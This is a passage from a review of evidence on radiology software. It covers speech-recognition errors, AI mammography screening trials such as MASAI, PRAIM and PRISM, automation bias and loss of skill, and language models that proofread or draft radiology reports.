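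The evidence for audits with feedback was more encouraging but weaker. The Mayo Clinic's error rate fell by 4.3% during 40 months of monthly checks, but the paper does not specify whether this means percentage points or a share of the earlier rate. A fall of 4.3 percentage points would be roughly a third or more of the earlier rate, while a relative fall of 4.3% would be less than half a percentage point. The study had no comparison group of radiologists without feedback, so the audit may not have caused the fall.

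Cork started monthly meetings about errors, adopted structured reports for some cancers and told radiologists what kinds of mistake to look for. AuntMinnieEurope gives conflicting accounts of the result, saying that the error rate was steady from 2008 to 2011 but also quoting Twomey as saying that it fell from 14% to 3%. Even if the rate fell, feedback from the audit can't have been the cause, because Twomey's group presented its findings to the department only after the audit.

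The Royal College of Radiologists' *Voice Recognition System Report Accuracy* recommends checking 50 reports per radiologist, which takes about an hour per radiologist. Dolin proposed checking five to ten. Samples this small can reveal a recurring error, such as a word the software regularly mishears in one person's speech, but they can easily miss rare ones. If 1.9% of a radiologist's reports contain a material error, as at the Mayo Clinic, there is a 38% chance that a sample of 50 will contain none.

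Basma's group suggested that radiologists proofread their reports six to 24 hours after dictating them, once the memory of the words had faded. None of these researchers tested this. The delay would also undo the main advantage of speech recognition, which is that reports no longer take a day to come back from a typist. In Zhou's study, doctors signed their notes a median of 23 hours after the text came back, and some signed notes still contained blanks. Most of the obvious errors had already been removed from those notes, so they are not a fair test of the idea, but a delay clearly doesn't help a doctor who doesn't read the text.

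Using transcriptionists remained the remedy with the best evidence. Du Toit and colleagues thought that having them correct the text produced by speech recognition software might be considerably more cost-effective than having radiologists do it. By then, most departments had adopted the software partly to avoid paying transcriptionists, and automated proofreading was still at an early stage.

### Harm to patients

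None of these studies followed patients to see whether a reporting error had changed their treatment. The researchers judged what an error could have done, usually by reading the sentence, and their judgements varied. The three radiologists who reviewed the Aberdeen errors thought that none would have changed a patient's treatment, although 37 reports contained errors that left the meaning unclear. In one, the software had written that a liver was "empty-handed dense". Twomey's group thought that 3% of the Cork reports contained errors that could significantly alter treatment. The most common of these was a missing word such as "no", followed by confusion between millimetres and centimetres.

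Other doctors sometimes catch such errors. Oncologists in Cork questioned reports that gave a tumour's size in centimetres when it looked like the same number of millimetres on the scan. Basma's group wrote that most of the errors it found did not alter patients' care, because a team had discussed every case. This is some reassurance for patients whose scans a team reviews, but it is little evidence of what happens when a family doctor receives only the report and has no images to compare it with.

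Zhou and colleagues came closest to tracing an error's consequences. In three of the signed notes with blanks, the missing word was clinically significant, so they checked whether the omissions had carried over into later records. They found no evidence of this, but three cases are too few to show how often it happens.

Brady calls poorly written reports a significant source of "potential harm", and the evidence shows only potential harm. Harm from an error that reads fluently would be hard to detect even if someone looked for it. A patient might have an unnecessary scan, or miss a necessary one, without anyone tracing the mistake to a missing word. Clark and colleagues point out that it would be almost impossible to tell whether the radiologist or the software had made the error without a recording.

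The number of patients exposed is much easier to estimate. The Mayo Clinic's transcriptionists checked 5% of reports and found material errors in 3,992 of them. If the sample was representative, radiologists there signed about 80,000 reports with material errors in 40 months, or about 2,000 a month.

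## Deep-learning detection software: trials and reliance, 2018 to 2026

Unlike older CAD, deep-learning detection software learns from examples which features of an image to measure. Some screening programmes have also begun to use it for a new purpose, deciding from its score whether one radiologist or two will read a mammogram.

### Learned features and a score for the whole examination

Many of the new products are convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through layers of small filters. Early layers detect simple patterns such as edges and specks, and later layers combine these into more complex ones. The Chicago group had designed its filters for specks of a known size. Deep-learning developers instead supply mammograms with known outcomes, and a training procedure adjusts the filters to reduce errors in the network's scores. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast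 Imaging* credits the progress to faster computers and, perhaps even more, to much larger collections of images.

R2 built its classifier with several hundred cases. The German company Vara used more than two million images, or about half a million examinations at four images each, according to Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Radiologists had outlined areas on more than 200,000 of them.

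Vara's software combines the scores of individual images into one score from 0 to 1 for the whole examination. It includes earlier mammograms if the clinic has them, which older CAD could not do. These earlier images may matter less than expected. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (2026) describes a Norwegian study of 30,724 tomosynthesis examinations in which adding earlier images did not significantly change the software's accuracy.

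Vara's software uses two thresholds, set by its developers, to tag roughly the least suspicious 60% of examinations as "normal" and to prepare an alert for the most suspicious 1.5%, or about 15 women in every 1,000. It does neither for the rest. Older CAD, by contrast, placed two to four false prompts on the average woman's mammograms.

### Using the score to assign readers

Other products grade each examination from 1 to 10. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* examined the scores of 1,254 cancers on such a scale. The software gave a score of 10 to 92.7% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 40.0% of the 305 interval cancers. It gave 23 of the interval cancers the lowest score. About 9% of the women without cancer also scored 10.

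The Norwegian figures suggest that a screening programme would miss few additional cancers if two radiologists read only the examinations with a score of 10 and one radiologist read the rest. Only 69 of the 949 cancers found at screening scored below 10, and just one of the two radiologists had suspected cancer in 21 of those. If a single reader missed half of the 21, the programme would lose about 1% of the cancers it now finds. It could gain more than that if radiologists examined mammograms with a score of 10 more carefully, provided that some of the 122 interval cancers with that score were already visible.

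For every 100 examinations, 90 would need one reading and ten would need two, for a total of 110 readings instead of 200, or 45% fewer. The percentage saving in hours is probably smaller, because the software removes mostly quick readings. Radiologists using Vara's software took a median of 16 seconds over examinations tagged normal, 30 seconds over those with no tag and 99 seconds over those with an alert.

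### The MASAI trial

The best evidence on this approach comes from the Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to double reading without AI. In the AI group, one radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images.

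Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the main result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The number of cancers found comes from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The recall figures come from *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* and cover only the first 80,033 women.

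| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Recall rate | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 28.3% | 24.8% |

Among those first 80,033 women, AI reduced the reading workload by 44.3%, almost exactly what the rule would predict.

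MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is at most slightly worse than the old one. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an interval cancer rate up to 20% higher with AI. The measured rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI narrowly passed the test because the upper end of that interval was just below the 20% limit. AusDoc's headline that AI "cuts" interval cancers overstates the evidence, because chance could easily explain a difference of about 11 cancers between two groups of 53,000 women each.

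The interval cancers in the AI group also looked somewhat less dangerous. In that group, 75 were invasive, compared with 89 in the other group, and 38 had grown beyond 2 cm or spread locally, compared with 48. Gommers and colleagues present these counts as description, not as a test of the difference.

The rise in sensitivity is unlikely to be due to chance, but few of the extra cancers found would otherwise have appeared between screens. Per 10,000 women, radiologists with AI found 64 cancers at screening instead of 50, while interval cancers fell only from about 18 to 16. Of the 14 extra cancers, about 12 would therefore have been found later, many of them at the next screen, or would never have caused the woman any problems.

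Those 12 raise sensitivity in either case. Sensitivity would have risen from about 74% to about 78% even if AI had prevented no interval cancers, because the extra cancers count as successes. Levman had argued that short follow-up understates the benefit of a tool that finds cancers early. But counting every extra cancer as a success overstates the benefit of a tool that finds harmless ones.

Among the first 80,033 women, screening with AI detected 41 more cancers than screening without it, and 22 of the 41 were in situ. The European position paper reports that most of the additional cancers in the whole trial were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and presents this as a sign of real benefit. That is plausible, but some small invasive cancers also grow too slowly to cause harm. If AI mainly finds cancers earlier, the women in the AI group should have fewer cancers at their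 next screen.

### What MASAI could not test

The trial covered four screening sites, all in southwest Sweden. It used one product, version 1.7.0 of ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara (Hall 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). Eisemann and colleagues criticise the trial and two other studies for lack of variety in equipment and radiologists. The software both assigned readers and marked images, so we can't tell from the results how much each contributed.

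MASAI also compared AI with two readers. This makes its result more impressive in Europe but harder to apply in the United States, where clinics have no second reader to drop and so would not save 44% of their readings. American radiologists also recall about 10% of women, five times the rate in Sweden, and the trial can't show whether AI would lower or raise the American rate.

### PRAIM: radiologists who chose when to use the software

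The German study PRAIM was much larger and covered more varied clinics, with 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. But it was not randomised, and the 119 radiologists chose for each examination whether to use Vara's software. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and the examination counted in the AI group if at least one of them filed the report through Vara's viewer.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

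The adjustment matters a great deal here because radiologists could see the "normal" tags in the worklist before opening an examination. Some read all the examinations tagged normal in Vara's viewer, then switched to their usual viewer for the rest. The usual viewers had better zoom, and suspicious cases were easier to discuss with colleagues if everyone had made their notes in the same program. As a result, the group without AI had more than its share of suspicious examinations, which made AI look less useful than it was.

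Eisemann and colleagues had not expected this and had to change their plan of analysis. They weighted the examinations so that the two groups matched in two respects, the software's tag and the set of radiologists who did the reading. Their raw counts show what difference this made:

| | Cancers per 1,000, with AI | Without AI | Recalls per 1,000, with AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged normal | 0.13 | 0.23 | 12 | 11 |
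| Not tagged normal | 15.7 | 12.5 | 92 | 70 |
| All, before adjustment | 6.4 | 6.0 | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| All, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 | 37.4 | 38.3 |

Before adjustment, AI seemed to add less than half a cancer and about six recalls per 1,000 women. After adjustment, it added one cancer and no recalls. Differences in the tags can't explain the change in recalls, because radiologists with AI recalled more women in both tag groups. The radiologists who used the software most often probably recalled more women even without it. Adjusting for that difference is right, but the favourable result then depends on how well the statistical model adjusted for it.

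The researchers checked for remaining bias by repeating the analysis with AI replaced by a placebo that should have no effect. The apparent effect was 0.8%, with a confidence interval from −9.9% to 11.6%. The small estimate is reassuring, but the wide interval leaves room for a bias of around ten percentage points in a result of 17.6%. Some of the researchers worked for Vara.

More than half of the additional cancers were DCIS, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, which could be due to chance. Older CAD had also shifted detection toward DCIS. Eisemann and colleagues have not yet reported interval cancers, which take two to three years of follow-up to count.

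### Alerts and reassurance in PRAIM

PRAIM reported in unusual detail how radiologists responded to the software. Vara's viewer showed an alert only after a radiologist had judged an examination unsuspicious. Alerts appeared in 2,233 of the 260,739 examinations in the AI group. The radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 of them, and 204 of those women turned out to have cancer.

One alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. Lehman and colleagues estimated, optimistically, that a radiologist using older CAD had to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false prompts to find one additional cancer. The other radiologist might have flagged some of the 204 cancers, so Eisemann and colleagues probably go too far in writing that these would otherwise have gone undetected. But even if the other radiologist would have caught half, the alerts would still have found far more additional cancers per alert than the old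 prompts did.

The "normal" tag worked in the opposite way, because radiologists saw it before they looked at the images. Among women whose examinations had this tag, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 women in the AI group and 25 in 107,164 in the other group. At the other group's rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group. The difference of 16 is at the edge of what chance could produce.

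Radiologists may have looked less carefully at mammograms that the software had cleared, which would be an error of omission. Alternatively, a radiologist who noticed something suspicious in an examination tagged normal could have switched to the usual viewer to report it, and the cancer could then have been counted in the other group. If the 16 cancers were in fact missed, that would be about one woman in 10,000, much less than the gain from the alerts.

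Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the "normal" tag may "exploit automation bias" to keep radiologists from recalling healthy women. They also calculated that if nobody read the examinations tagged normal, the reading workload would fall by 56.7%, but the AI group would miss the 20 cancers its radiologists found among them.

### Other programmes with two readers

Much like Gilbert's British trial, ScreenTrustCAD tested whether one radiologist with software could replace two. In Gilbert's trial, one radiologist with older CAD found about as many cancers as two radiologists, but with more recalls. In ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist with AI found 261 cancers to two radiologists' 250, and there were 4% fewer recalls. Both studies applied the two methods to the same women, so differences between patients can't explain either result.

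Results from routine use are less consistent. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that when the Danish programme used AI, cancer detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. In a Spanish programme, detection rose from 5.8 to 9.0 per 1,000, but recalls also rose, from 5.4% to 6.1% (*Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*). This 55% increase in detection is so much larger than MASAI's that the women screened with and without AI probably differed in other ways.

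Google's software shows how results can change between the laboratory and the clinic. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested it on 115,973 old mammograms from five British screening services. Its sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist, partly because the 39 months of follow-up counted many cancers that appeared long after the screen. Its specificity was slightly lower than the radiologist's. The researchers then ran the software at 12 sites on 9,266 current examinations, without letting it affect care. Its scores were distributed differently there, so the researchers had to reset the threshold.

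Such a shift is easy to overlook. If scores at a new clinic run slightly higher, a threshold that flagged 5% of women in testing might flag 8%, even though the software has not changed. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* describes a more serious case: a model performed much worse at an outside hospital until researchers retrained it on local images.

A larger British trial began in November 2026. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* says that nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites will take part over three years. The trial will test whether one specialist, assisted by AI, is enough to read most mammograms. With that many sites, it should show much more than MASAI could about how results vary between clinics.

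### One reader with AI: Korea and the United States

In the Korean study AI-STREAM, one radiologist read each mammogram, as in the United States. The radiologist read it first without AI and then with it, and the analysis covered 24,543 women in the national screening programme (Springer Nature Communities' *The AI-STREAM Study*). Breast specialists found 13.8% more cancers with AI and general radiologists 26.4% more, without an increase in recalls, according to Medical Economics' *AI-powered mammography screening shows promise in new study*. That article relies on an announcement by Lunit, which sells such software.

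AI-STREAM used the same sequential design as Freer and Ulissey's study in Plano, and its increase in cancer detection may be overstated for similar reasons. Its stable recall rate is more encouraging, since recalls rose in the Plano study.

PRISM, a randomised trial of AI in American single reading, is under way. It will assign about 400,000 screening mammograms at six medical centres to a radiologist working with or without Transpara. UCLA Radiology's *UCLA leads $16 million PRISM trial testing the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites the history of CAD as a reason to do the trial before AI is used universally. The trial's leaders include Diana Miglioretti, Joann Elmore and Christoph Lee, who had all studied or written about the failure of older CAD. The main outcomes are recalls and cancers found, and the researchers will also survey radiologists about relying on AI too much or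 too little.

The design avoids the bias that affected PRAIM. Soon after the technologist takes the images, a computer assigns the examination to be read with or without AI, so radiologists can't sort their work by whether AI is available (*Screening mammograms with or without AI assistance for breast cancer detection*). Each radiologist will read many mammograms with AI and many without it. In June 2026 the trial's registry entry listed all six sites as recruiting, and the trial had no results.

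Even PRISM may not show whether detection software reduces interval cancers. With 200,000 mammograms in each group and about five cancers found per 1,000, a 15% increase in detection should be easy to distinguish from chance. But if interval cancers occur at the rate in Lehman's study, each group will have only about 140. A 12% reduction, as in MASAI, would mean about 17 fewer cancers, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

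Most of the PRISM mammograms will use tomosynthesis, which could also matter. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* cites a large study in which a commercial product did at least as well as radiologists on ordinary digital mammograms but raised far more false alarms on tomosynthesis.

### When the software gives wrong advice

In the trials, the software was mostly right, so they reveal little about what happens when it is wrong. Experimenters can answer that by supplying wrong advice on purpose. Dratsch and colleagues did so in 2023 with 27 radiologists, who graded mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion while seeing a suggested grade. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026), the radiologists chose the right grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the figures were:

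| Experience | Right grade despite a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 45.5% |

These drops are much larger than any in the experiments with older CAD, partly because the software suggested a complete answer, the grade, instead of marking a place to check. The figures compare radiologists' accuracy when the advice was correct with their accuracy when it was wrong, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done without advice. If they would have graded 60% of the same mammograms correctly on their own, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by considerably less than the comparison implies.

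The later paper *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) included that missing baseline. Nine readers assessed 20 scans of the brain's blood vessels with and without AI marks. The researchers looked at scans where the software had falsely marked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these scans as clearly normal without AI, but only 23.3% with the false marks. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% among very experienced readers.

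Each of those groups produced only 30 readings, so the steady result for the most experienced readers is encouraging but tentative. The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study still made errors when given bad advice, though less often than the others. Both experiments suggest that inexperienced readers are more vulnerable to errors of commission. The reanalysis by Povyakalo and colleagues had suggested that strong readers may be more vulnerable to errors of omission, which neither experiment was designed to measure.

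Radiologists can also miss disease that the software correctly flags. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* (2025) tested software that looks for a type of bowel obstruction on children's abdominal X-rays. Alone, the software had a sensitivity and specificity of 81.7%. It did not improve the sensitivity of three radiologists, which was 49.7% without it and 47.6% with it, but their specificity rose from 77.1% to 93.0%.

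The radiologists seem to have accepted the software's advice when it cleared a child and ignored it when it flagged one. If they had copied its answers, they would have found many more of the sick children. Some radiologists may have treated older CAD the same way.

### Explanations, uncertainty and the order of reading

Developers have tried to help users judge when to rely on the software by showing them why it reached its result. A common method is a heatmap, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the score. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), participants received heatmaps and a yes-or-no verdict on X-rays. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the software was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, accuracy rose by 13.0 points and fell by 9.6.

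The heatmaps did not prevent people from following wrong advice, though these figures combine the effects of heatmap and verdict. An average gain can hide the harm done by wrong advice. Students gained 4.4 points overall, which implies that the software was right on about six images in ten. If it had been right on nine in ten, they would have gained almost 11 points on average but still done worse on the images it got wrong.

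A general warning may not help much either. The 2026 review that describes Dratsch's experiment also reports a chest X-ray study in which clinicians followed incorrect advice even after the researchers told them the system was unreliable.

Telling radiologists which individual results to distrust is more promising. At the RSNA meeting that ended in December 2026, Manisha Bahl of Massachusetts General Hospital and her colleagues presented software that sorts mammograms into three zones: reliable positive results, reliable negative results, and results the radiologist should ignore. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports a sensitivity of 61.7% without AI, 73.3% with ordinary AI scores and 95% with the zones, although it also gives the last figure as 93%. Specificity did not differ significantly.

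This is a conference result from an unusual set of cases. Among the mammograms that unaided readers cleared, about one in three came from a woman with cancer, whereas in screening the proportion is roughly one in 1,000. Bahl said larger studies were needed. They should include enough cases where the software gives a wrong answer with high confidence, because the zones give radiologists more reason to follow the software in those cases.

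Another safeguard is to have radiologists read the images before seeing the software's output, as the FDA required for the first CAD product. In PRAIM, radiologists formed their own opinion before seeing an alert, but they saw the "normal" tag before they read the examination. Hiding the tag until they had finished should reduce errors of omission, but it would also lose much of the time saved, because radiologists read tagged examinations faster. PRAIM did not compare the two orders, so the size of that trade-off is unknown.

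Readers who assess an image before seeing the AI result can still be tempted to defer to it afterwards. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainees reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI result. When they changed the grade, they sometimes said that AI had shown them something they had overlooked, and about as often that they trusted it more than their own judgement. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in AI, not anything new they had seen in the image.

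### Loss of skill

Radiologists who rely on software for years may become worse at reading images without it. *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice* (2025) found high trust in AI among staff at a Swedish hospital, but left open whether using it makes radiologists less skilled.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found only one study that directly measured a loss of skill after doctors began using AI, and it concerned colonoscopy. Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. After they had begun using AI, the rate in examinations they did without it was 22.4%, about a fifth lower. Because the study compared results from before and after, a change in patients or working conditions could explain part of the fall.

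The result may not carry over to mammography. A doctor doing a colonoscopy has to steer the camera and search at the same time, and could get used to waiting for the software's marks, while a radiologist can return to a still image. But AI-supported screening can also reduce how much practice radiologists get. If a programme cuts readings by 44% and keeps the same staff, a radiologist who read 10,000 mammograms a year will read 5,600.

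PRISM could provide the first good evidence in radiology on whether using AI leads to a loss of skill, because its radiologists will keep reading half of their mammograms without AI. The researchers could compare the radiologists' unaided sensitivity in the second year with the first. A loss of skill would also make AI look more beneficial in the trial than it was, because the radiologists would do worse in the group without AI.

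### Which of the old problems remain

Researchers blamed the failure of older CAD on false prompts, extra work and the way radiologists responded to the software. Some of these can now be compared directly:

| | Older CAD | Deep-learning software |
|---|---|---|
| Marks or alerts | 2 to 4 false prompts per woman | Alert shown in 0.9% of examinations (PRAIM) |
| Share that radiologists rejected | 97.4% (Plano) | 52% (PRAIM) |
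| Reading work | 19% more time per mammogram (Tchou) | 44% less reading workload (MASAI) |
| DCIS found per 1,000 women, without and with software | 0.9 and 1.2 (Lehman) | 0.8 and 1.4 (PRAIM) |

False prompts have become much less common, at least in the two-reader programmes that set their thresholds carefully. This probably explains much of the improvement, because radiologists have more reason to take an alert seriously when alerts are rare. The extra work has also disappeared, but only where the software replaces a reading. An American radiologist who reads every mammogram and then checks the AI result could still spend more time.

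Radiologists still reject about half of the alerts that contradict them. Eisemann and colleagues don't yet know how many of the rejected alerts marked real cancers. Following up the 1,156 examinations in which alerts were rejected would be a version of the review that Nishikawa recommended for older CAD.

Reliance on a clear result may have become a bigger risk. Older CAD left fairly few mammograms unmarked, so a lack of prompts could reassure radiologists only some of the time. Vara's software tags more than half of examinations as normal, and a low Transpara score removes the second reader who might have caught an oversight. Both products are accurate enough that this reassurance is nearly always justified. But 60% of the interval cancers in the Norwegian study scored below 10, so the software gave low scores to many of the cancers that radiologists had also missed.

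The shift towards DCIS also remains, and may have grown. Critics of older CAD could point out that the number of invasive cancers found did not rise. MASAI's results are better on this point, since the position paper reports that most of the additional cancers were invasive, but nobody yet knows how many of them would have caused harm.

Products also still change faster than researchers can test them. Fenton's critics objected in 2011 that his data came from outdated software. Vara updated its product ten times during PRAIM and replaced the AI models three times. The women in MASAI had their mammograms in 2021 and 2022, and the trial's main result appeared in 2026. A clinic that buys the software today will probably get a later version than the one in the published trial. The clinic's equipment and patients may also shift the scores, as they did with Google's software at the 12 British sites.

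## Language models that check and draft reports, 2023 to 2026

By 2022 nearly all radiologists accepted speech recognition, according to RSNA, and researchers were looking for software that could catch errors as transcriptionists once had. Jae Ho Sohn of the University of California, San Francisco, and his co-workers trained a language model on 114,008 radiology reports, using examples in which they had inserted, deleted or replaced words. Sohn wanted it to warn radiologists about likely recognition errors before they signed a report. Much of this research has since moved to large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Some also write parts of the report.

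### Recognisers that invent text

MedSpeak and similar products combined separate models of sounds, pronunciation and word order. Many recent recognisers use a single neural network instead. OpenAI's Whisper, from 2022, learned from 680,000 hours of speech, according to *Calm-Whisper* (2025). One part of the network turns the recording into numbers, and another part writes the text piece by piece. At each step it estimates:

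P(next word | sound, all the words so far)

MedSpeak used only the previous two words as context. More context helps the software choose words that fit, but it also lets the software continue with plausible text when the audio provides little information, and each invented word then influences the next.

*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) describes the main study of such invented text, by Koenecke and colleagues (2024). They used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a research collection of recordings of people with aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts (roughly 130) contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. In 38% of those (about 50), the invented text was potentially harmful because it described violence, made up associations or implied false authority.

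Invented text was more common in recordings with long pauses, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). Radiologists also pause while they look at the images, but they usually speak fluently and on a narrow subject, so the 1% figure can't be applied to radiology reports.

Researchers also test recognisers on recordings without speech. They can't use the word error rate, which divides by the number of spoken words, so they count how often the software writes any text. The latest large version of Whisper wrote text for 40.3% of the recordings in one test and 86.9% in another, by Aparin, Popov and colleagues in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026). *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reported that four other recent recognisers invented text for 25% to 36% of the files.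 The rate evidently depends on the choice of sounds, and developers can lower it. Aparin and colleagues reduced the 86.9% rate to 27.3% by adjusting the network's internal signals, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech.

*Calm-Whisper* argues that reviewers can recognise and remove most inventions. This is plausible for the subtitle phrases and applause markers that Whisper often produces from silence. But if a recogniser adapted to radiology invented "no pleural effusion", the sentence would look like any other in the report.

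### Proofreading planted errors

Researchers test automated proofreaders on reports with either planted or real errors. *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports* cites an early experiment in which GPT-4 detected errors about as well as board-certified radiologists. Later tests with planted errors have had less favorable results.

For *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors* (2026), Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues made four altered copies of each of 256 reports, with one error in each copy. GPT-4.1 noticed an error in 66.5% of the copies and Llama 3.3 in 54.0%. GPT-4.1's detection rate varied widely with the kind of error:

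| Planted error | CT | MRI | X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong place or side of the body | 81.7% | 49.0% | 79.2% |
| Physically impossible finding | 46.2% | 33.7% | 47.9% |
| Contradiction about diagnosis or stage | 88.5% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| Unsuitable recommendation | 72.1% | 79.8% | 85.4% |

The impossible findings included "metal calcifications" in the brain. A radiologist who reads the text would spot these errors at once, as with the "empty-handed dense" liver in Aberdeen. Naming the wrong side of the body is more dangerous because the sentence still makes sense. If a report mentions the side only once, neither software nor a person can detect the mistake from the text alone, so a score of 100% may have been impossible.

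These results don't show the best that language models can do, because both models were already more than a year old and the researchers gave them no examples to learn from. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, examples raised the share of errors that DeepSeek-R1 found from 60.9% to 84.4%. Two groups of trainee radiologists found 51.6% and 53.1%. More senior radiologists found between 68.8% and 93.8%, which did not differ significantly from the model's result.

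### Proofreading real reports

Every altered report in the study by Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues contained an error, so the study couldn't measure how often the software would raise a false alarm. In practice most reports have no serious error, so false alarms can outnumber the errors found, as they can in cancer detection. *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of software with 90% specificity checking 1,000 reports, of which 1% contain an error. The software would raise 99 false alarms and find at most ten errors. The paper also cites an earlier experiment on 10,000 real reports in which only 6% of GPT-4's alerts were correct.

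Kim and colleagues tried to improve this by dividing the task into steps. A small, cheap model first removed everything except the findings and the conclusion. A stronger model then listed possible errors and, in a separate step, checked each one against the whole report. This last step dismissed alerts such as one about a liver described as having "normal morphology" and also lesions. The two descriptions are compatible because "normal morphology" refers to the organ's overall shape.

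On 1,000 American reports, alerts fell from 191 with a single prompt to 88 with the three steps, while the number of errors found rose from 12 to 14. About one alert in six was now correct. If a radiologist spends a minute on each alert, reviewing all 88 costs about $417 at the salary Kim and colleagues assumed, compared with $5.57 for running the models. False alarms are therefore still the main expense. The reviewers checked only the reports that the software had flagged, so nobody knows how many errors it missed.

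Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, tested the Qwen3 model on 95,582 reports from a hospital in Kunming, China. Senior doctors had already reviewed the juniors' drafts, but 4.6% of the reports still contained an error. Two senior radiologists had labelled every report, so the team could count missed errors. Qwen3 flagged 99% of the reports with errors, and 90% of its alerts were correct.

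| Test on real reports | Reports | Errors found per 1,000 reports | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, single prompt | 1,000 | 12 | 6% |
| Kim and colleagues, three steps | 1,000 | 14 | 16% |
| DeepSeek-R1, emergency reports | 800 | 146 | 57% |
| Wang and colleagues | 95,582 | about 46 | 90% |

The higher error rate in Kunming explains only part of its better result. Qwen3 raised about five false alarms per 1,000 reports, compared with 74 for Kim's three-step method. Even if only 1.4% of the Kunming reports had contained errors, about 70% of the alerts would have been correct. The definition of an error probably matters more. Wang and colleagues counted misspellings and misnumbered conclusions, which software can identify reliably, whereas Kim's categories covered only changes to the medical content. Of the contradictions Qwen3 flagged between the findings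 and the conclusion, 75% were real. Its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was also lower at a second hospital, at 0.94 instead of 0.98.

Wang and colleagues also compared Qwen3 with three radiologists on 300 reports that all contained errors. The model identified 96% of the errors and the radiologists 45% to 67%. An error counted only if the model or radiologist also assigned it to the right one of five categories, so the gap in detection alone could be much smaller. The model took about six seconds per report and the radiologists about a minute.

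In *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) took real errors from another source, the revision records of 4,480 reports, which showed what doctors had later changed. This avoids artificial mistakes but leaves out errors that nobody noticed.

None of these tests compared signed reports from radiologists who had an automated proofreader with reports from radiologists who didn't. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* notes that tests with planted errors can't show that live reporting improves. Most early evaluations of CAD had the same limitation. Radiologists may dismiss some correct alerts along with the false ones, as they did with CAD prompts.

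### Conclusions generated from dictated findings

A radiology report usually ends with an "impression", a short conclusion for the referring doctor about what the findings mean. Several products and experimental systems now draft it from the findings the radiologist has dictated. These systems have to select the findings that matter and summarise them, whereas speech recognition only has to transcribe the radiologist's words.

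Generated impressions don't always save work. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (Huang, Zhu and Ni, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Serapio and colleagues in which radiologists took 18.3 seconds to edit a generated impression and changed about 12 words, compared with 12.2 seconds and six words for the radiologist baseline. The comparison covers only editing, so a generated impression might still be quicker than dictating one.

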